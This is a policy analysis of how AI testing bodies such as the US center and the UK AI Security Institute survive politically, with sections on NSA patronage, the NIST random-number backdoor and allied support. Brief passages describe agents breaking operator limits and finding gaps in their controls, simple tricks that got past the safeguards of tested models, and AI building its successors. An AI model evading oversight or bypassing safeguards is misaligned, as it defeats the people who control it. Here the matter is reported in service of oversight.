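| Testing software | 50% | $50,000 | $88,000 | $97,000 |
| A guidance document | 10% | $10,000 | $27,000 | $41,000 |

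If the company could prevent the closure for $30,000 and looked only one year ahead, it would spend the money to save the identifiers and the software, but not the guidance. Losing the guidance would cost it more than $30,000 a year from the fourth year on, long after the body had closed.

### Which AI outputs have users

The most widely used software from an AI testing body is probably Inspect, which the UK institute released in 2024 for building and running tests of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, switched to Inspect for the version of its measurements published in January 2026. METR now depends on Inspect, since changing such software means rebuilding tests and checking that old and new results are comparable. But Inspect is open source, so anyone may copy and modify it, and an outside group, Meridian Labs, already helps develop it.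 If the institute closed, METR could keep using its copy while others took over the maintenance.

Guidance has a more formal role. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, in January 2023, and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially follows the latest version of the supplement or another recognized framework. This gives companies a good reason to follow the guidance but very little reason to protect the people who write it, because the 2024 version would remain the latest one if NIST never revised it again.

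The framework is also older than the US center, and NIST could maintain it without the center. The center's own draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models seems to have no comparable legal role. Companies that value NIST's framework might defend NIST's budget without caring what happens to the center.

Shared definitions are even easier to keep. Staff from both the US center and the UK institute helped write the 2025 edition of NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, which gives each kind of attack a standard name. Security teams can go on using those names for free. Daniel wants Congress to update the information-sharing law to cover "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another one on its answers. Putting such a term into law would make it last longer, but Congress would need the testers' help only to change the definition.

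An AI testing body could make users depend on it more by publishing something they need continually, such as a register of newly discovered weaknesses in AI models, with an identifier for each. A hospital's contract could then require its supplier to fix any registered weakness within 30 days, and the hospital would need new entries for as long as the contract lasted. Security companies could build the identifiers into their products, as they did with CVE. The body would have to withhold details that could help an attacker. It could not run the register under an order like the one that stopped the US center's reports in June.

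## National security agencies as patrons of civilian testing

The officials who told the US center to stop publishing in June 2026 wanted AI testing to give more weight to national security. The security agencies could still be the center's strongest allies inside the government. The most important is the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has supporters in both parties, far more money than the center, and an AI center of its own.

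### What each side has to offer

A spy agency that wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from the developer. Developers have customers in countries where the NSA eavesdrops, so some would probably rather give their models to a measurement agency. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026) that much of the industry sees the US center as the natural point of contact for testing.

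The center's staff of about 30 also have skills that the security agencies need. Transformer wrote in July that many people considered them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Because their evaluations are unclassified, they can discuss the results with a developer's engineers, most of whom have no security clearance. Some people told CNN that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. A civilian body can also warn the public, as the center did when it published its findings about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

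In return, the security agencies could offer money. In May, a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the spy agencies. That is 900 times what Congress gives the center in a year. Federal law generally lets one agency pay another for services, so the NSA could buy tests from the center without waiting for Congress to raise the center's budget.

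Such payments could make the center dependent on one customer. Suppose a security agency paid it $15 million a year on top of its $10 million from Congress. The center could more than double in size, but 60% of its income would come from an agency that might later build its own laboratory. If that happened, the center would have to lay off most of its staff.

The security agencies could also share secrets with civilian testers, who can't recognise a leaked secret without access to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that it is hard for anyone but the government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

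The NSA's standing in Congress would also help, but legislators may prefer to give the work to the NSA itself. In the American AI Security Act, the November bill that would make testing compulsory, a Democrat and a Republican chose the NSA to review the models.

### From chairing a taskforce to being consulted

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the center announced a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency, CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The center chaired the group, and the members agreed to lend experts and equipment and to develop tests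 and assess risks together.

The taskforce outlasted the Biden administration and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The taskforce probably helped the center survive, since a new administration had less reason to close a body that the Pentagon and the nuclear laboratories were working with. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the trade associations' arguments about innovation may have mattered as much.

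The president's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts other agencies in charge of a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

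The order never names the center. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, as they design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold.

The coming order may also explain why the center had to take down its announcement of three new testing agreements in May. CNN's sources said the White House told it that the announcement would conflict with the order. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported at the time that the staff got no explanation. According to Gold, the center also had to stay away from meetings with other agencies. That would make coordination hard, though Transformer reported in July that the center would play a "crucial" role in the White House's work on voluntary standards.

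### A patron that can do the work itself

The NSA announced its own AI Security Center in September 2023, before the US center existed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs it and several other parts of the government to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

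The NSA may not need the center's help to get models either. Defense One (2026) reported in May that the NSA had been testing Anthropic's Mythos, two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If a developer will let the NSA test its model during a dispute with the Pentagon, the center's access to companies is a weaker selling point than it first appears.

In May the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) argued that the intelligence agencies should contribute to testing without owning it, because AI affects far more than cybersecurity and the NSA is not the place to look for expertise on biological weapons. This is a good argument against giving the NSA all the testing, but a weaker one for Commerce's own center,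 which also has to borrow much of its weapons expertise.

The center also has no formal place in Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July. The law firm Steptoe lists Gold Eagle's members under the executive order as the Treasury, the national cyber director, the Pentagon, the NSA, Homeland Security and CISA. Commerce, which houses the center and NIST, may have been left out because Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software, while the center tests AI models. But AI models are finding many of those flaws, and NIST already adds information to the public list of them, so NIST would have been an obvious member.

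Gold Eagle gained public supporters quickly. In the month it launched, the industry associations warned that a lapse in the information-sharing law would endanger the program, Federal News Network reported. The center's supporters took about eight months to send their first letter to Congress. However, the associations were mainly defending their members' legal protection, and Gold Eagle gave them a timely argument for it. The program also has little money of its own. The White House (2026) said it would use existing resources, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it for 2027.

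In October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads it. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, so none of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

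### The October guidance

The center did better on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The center wrote them with CISA and the NSA's AI center. The practices draw on the center's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. It advises developers to assume that agents will often find gaps in their controls, and to keep agents away from the systems that monitor them. After an incident, it advises them to preserve the evidence and verify that the stronger controls work before restarting the agent. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably,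 and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

This guidance is the best evidence that the US center can work with security agencies and keep a public role. It is available to everyone, and it covers AI systems that escape human control, a broader subject than cyberattacks and weapons. But it asks developers to report incidents voluntarily to both the US center and the NSA's center. Developers will therefore get used to dealing with the NSA, and if the US center closed, they would already have somewhere else to send their reports.

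### Safer, narrower and less public

The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems reflect human values, toward security. The center's mission is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The security agencies may not have caused this shift, because the Trump administration narrowed the center's purpose when renaming it in June 2025, a year before the order that put the NSA in charge of the threshold. The center may have survived only because it worked on these subjects.

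The halt on publication had at least one exception, which suggests what kind of result the administration was willing to release. On 17 July, about five weeks after news of the halt, NIST (2026) released the center's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledged the model's strengths, concluding that it was probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release in June. Its skill at cyberattacks was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. Someone relying on the center's reports that summer could have learned more about this Chinese model than about the latest American ones.

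The work on Chinese models also won the center a Republican defender. On 26 June, before other members of Congress raised the matter in August, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House officials helping to manage the center. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praises the DeepSeek evaluations and asks the two officials to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later. Budd may have helped, but officials may have planned to release it anyway.

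His letter shows how security work can protect a testing body. A senator who might never defend an institution founded by President Biden can defend one that helps the United States compete with China. He can also be satisfied with far fewer published findings than a safety campaigner would want. The center's security work has probably made closure less likely and given officials a respectable reason to keep its findings about American models secret.

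### The random-number standard

NIST has relied on the NSA before. A 1987 law made NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified government computer systems and directed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. Many banks, software companies and foreign users adopted NIST's encryption standards voluntarily, because they trusted NIST and could not easily check the mathematics themselves. NIST's cryptographers therefore had a large group of outside users who depended on their work, which the US center lacks.

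Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating them, one of which came from the NSA. The next year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever designed this method could have held on to secret information that would let them predict its output. They did not accuse the NSA of doing so, and NIST kept the method in its standard.

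Using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported in September 2013 that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing standards. The Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, but within days it advised against using the method and reopened the standard for public comment. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied intending to weaken its products.

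NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to review how the agency develops its cryptographic standards. They included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of a widely used encryption system, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In their July 2014 report, they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make its process more open. They said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but had to be able to evaluate that advice and reject it. By then NIST had dropped the method from its draft revision, and the final version appeared without it in 2015. The NSA has never publicly admitted to planting a backdoor. Michael Wertheimer, then its director of research, wrote in 2015 that it was "regrettable" that the agency had kept supporting the method after researchers warned about it.

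The affair hurt NIST's relations with people who had no complaint about its other work. In 2014 the House Science Committee, which was usually friendly to NIST, voted to remove the legal requirement that NIST consult the NSA on standards, though the change did not become law. Companies and foreign governments had to question whether they could trust even standards in which nobody had found a flaw. In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, were resisting two unrelated encryption methods that the NSA wanted as international standards, partly because they no longer trusted the agency.

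If the suspicions are right, the NSA gained a secret way to read some communications, and NIST and its users suffered most of the harm when the story became public. A security agency can value a civilian body highly and still damage it, because the body's usefulness depends partly on other people's trust.

NIST recovered much of its reputation. In 2016 it invited cryptographers around the world to propose encryption that could resist quantum computers. They spent years attacking each other's designs in public, and NIST published the first resulting standards in 2024. But some suspicion remained, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in the project.

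An AI testing body would find it harder to recover in this way. Shumow and Ferguson could examine the random-number method because NIST had published it, but outsiders can't examine a classified benchmark. The NSA also has conflicting interests when it tests AI, since a weakness in a popular model could help it spy. Developers might fear that the NSA would keep such a weakness secret, and foreign customers might fear the same about a model that had passed the test.

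The center could reduce these doubts by naming the agencies that contributed to each test and publishing its methods even when it has to withhold the results. Security agencies could add a classified annex without the right to edit the public report. The center would find it harder to follow the 2014 panel's recommendation to have enough experts to reject the NSA's advice. It has about 30 people to cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, so it will often have to rely on another agency's account of the classified evidence.

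## Britain's AI Security Institute and the support of allied governments

The UK institute works closely with British intelligence and still publishes much of what it finds. Like the US center, it dates from late 2023 and has no statute of its own, but it has had far more money, and ministers from two parties have backed it. The most serious threat to its work came in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked American developers to withhold new models from it.

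### Two parties and three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, set up the institute around the time of the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He lost the July 2024 general election to Labour, led by Keir Starmer. Within weeks the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying they were unfunded, but it kept the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, so it had its own need for people who understood those models.

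Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that neither Starmer nor his Labour successor, Andy Burnham, has produced the expected AI bill. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the institute in June 2025 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A minister could presumably close a directorate without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

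In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "safety" in the institute's name with "security". According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change", which can only be true if little of it had concerned bias. A leading Republican senator had attacked AI safety efforts over bias three months earlier, so the new focus may have made the institute easier for the Trump administration to accept, though the British government did not give that as a reason.

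### Money, staff and published tests

DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four years. This is a 9% cut before inflation, although the department described the money as enough to maintain current operations. It also called the figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from disappointing work. Even so, the institute could plan four years ahead, while the US center needs a new appropriation every year.

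The October 2026 Budget added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. The announcement followed a run of incidents involving AI agents. Two days before it, companies and governments around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

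Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. Transformer estimated in July that the institute had almost six times the US center's funding, counting the center's loan, and more than three times as many staff, which implies that the institute had over 90 people.

The institute published its first results in May 2024. It had tested five unnamed models and found that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five. Later that year, it and the US center published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, described this test in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

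### Why it has fared better

Technical reputation helps, but it explains little of the difference, since the US center's staff are also highly regarded. The institute's staff have better access to those in charge. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI, yet he runs the institute under Labour. By contrast, Collin Burns lost the job at the US center partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

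Ministers also need the institute themselves. Britain has no major AI developer of its own (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company), so testing other countries' models is one of its few sources of influence. Without the institute, ministers would have much less to offer at the next summit. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as central to Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI and play a different role from Brussels, which has preferred regulation.

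When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By December, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the institute about AI systems that might build their successors, he had taken personal charge of the issue. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also asked the institute to publish its letter, six months after the White House had told the US center to stop publishing.

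Outside government, the trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million a "welcome win". Like OpenAI's support for the US center, the industry's support might weaken if Parliament gave the institute a veto, but Parliament seems unlikely to do so soon. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

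The funding settlement seems to come mostly from ministers' support. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can nearly always pass its own budget, so the prime minister and the chancellor can usually fund what they want. In the US, by contrast, broad support in Congress has not been enough to raise the center's budget. But the concentration of power in Britain would also make the institute easy to close. It has had three prime ministers who found it useful, and nobody knows how it would do under one who took office wanting to close it.

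### Ten members and a change of name

The institutes also have their own organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which launched in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The British, American and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, which tried shared tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The second tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and the third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and skill at cyberattacks. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses that a single institute would miss, such as a safeguard that works in English but fails in Telugu. The published reports on the second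 and third exercises list participants from all ten members except the United States.

In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member. The new name left out "safety", which the British and American bodies had already dropped from their own names.

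The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on a NIST document about evaluation. Canada's institute argued for disclosing as much as possible about tests, except details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

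### What allies did in 2025 and 2026

An ally could protect another country's institute by making itself a necessary partner in shared tests. The 2025 exercises went ahead without the United States, so they gave Washington no reason to keep the center. Partners would badly miss a member only if a test depended on something that member alone had, such as classified data or early access to a model. Even then, the harm would fall mainly on the partners, who have no vote in Congress.

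Formal agreements have been weak too. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model. De Zoete said Anthropic had not shared the model with any organisation outside the United States. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back further models until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro, a senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

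The request came as Burnham was promoting the institute at the United Nations. Trump quickly dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Britain got its access back in October. NDTV Profit cites a Telegraph report that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this. Narayan partly credited a meeting between King Charles III and technology executives. The institute was soon testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on foreign technology.

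So an allied government can change American policy on testing, at least when its ministers care enough to lobby. But Britain was defending its own institute's access. No allied government seems to have objected publicly when the Trump administration renamed the US center, removed its director or stopped its reports. The accounts in ABC News and Hindustan Times mention OpenAI, other companies and members of Congress, but no ally. Diplomats usually complain in private, so the lack of public objections is only weak evidence that allies said nothing. There is also no public sign that belonging to the network changed any of these decisions.

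A diplomatic role may better protect an institute whose government wants to lead internationally. The UK institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. If they come to rely on it, a later prime minister who closed it would have to explain the decision to them. The US center's official work includes representing American interests abroad. That may have been one reason to keep it in 2025, since leaving the network would have let other countries write the methods. But a president who dislikes global rules has little reason to value taking part in discussions about them.

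An ally can also preserve a closed institute's methods and take in its staff. Some of NIST's work already survives in the network's guidance, and anyone can copy the UK institute's testing software for free. Staff are harder to move. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries' institutes will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but exchanging a few people is a much smaller step than taking in a closed institute's staff. American testers who moved could not take classified knowledge with them.

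### What aviation gets from mutual recognition

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) points to aviation as a model for AI. In 1944 governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced differing national rules with a common framework. Governments have since made closer bilateral agreements. Under the one between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, each side's regulator accepts much of the other's work when certifying aircraft, so Boeing can sell in Europe without repeating every test there.

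Mutual recognition gives an exporter a financial reason to defend its home regulator. Suppose ten countries, including its own, each require a test that costs the exporter $3 million a year. If they all accept the home regulator's test, the exporter pays $3 million. If the home regulator closes and the other nine countries require their own tests, it pays $27 million. The exporter would therefore spend up to $24 million a year to keep the regulator open.

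This works only if the manufacturer can't use another country's regulator instead. If other countries would accept a British test just as readily, the manufacturer could pay $3 million in London and let its home regulator close. Aviation rules prevent this by giving the main responsibility for a design to the authority of the country where it originates. An AI agreement without a similar rule would make testing bodies interchangeable, which would be good for testing but would give American developers little reason to defend the US center.

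Recognition also depends on trust. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China, Britain and the European Union grounded the airplane before the FAA did. The European regulator then did its own review and cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Boeing had good reason to want foreign regulators to trust the FAA, but the harm from losing that trust became obvious only after the crashes.

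Exporters can also fail to persuade their government. The British aerospace industry wanted the country to stay in the European Union's aviation safety agency after Brexit, but the government withdrew Britain at the end of 2020.

AI has nothing like these agreements yet. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a government test before a model goes on sale, so developers have no duplicate tests to avoid. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, but developers can do these themselves. Britain and Canada plan to develop standards that would let them recognise each other's security practices. That is a start, but developers would lose money from an institute's closure only if customers or regulators abroad demanded a certificate from it.

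### When foreign support does harm

On the day the network launched, Senator Ted Cruz sent the US attorney general a letter about foreign influence on American AI policy. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he called the UK institute a "regulator", which it was not, and accused European governments of trying to regulate inside the United States. He asked why the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit holding a conference with the institute in San Francisco, had not registered as a foreign agent. He also complained that the Biden administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU without explicit direction from Congress, and that it had not shown Congress the memorandum with Britain.

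Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee and became its chairman in January. The US center's supporters were trying to get a codification bill through Congress before the end of the year. A public appeal from London on the center's behalf would have given Cruz more evidence for his argument. There is no sign that his letter decided the bill's fate, but it gives allies a good reason to keep quiet and may partly explain why they did in 2026. A statute requiring the center to work with foreign institutes would at least address his complaint about Congress.

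Allies can still help without saying anything about the center. The center's reports on American models have stopped, but the UK institute still tests some of the same models, and a congressional aide in Washington can read what it publishes. If the center closed, part of its work would continue in London.

How much would continue depends partly on the White House. An administration hostile enough to close the center could also repeat its September request to the developers, and the UK institute would then have to wait for a model's public release before testing it. It could test open-weight models without permission and other models once they were on sale, but its warnings would come too late to delay the release.
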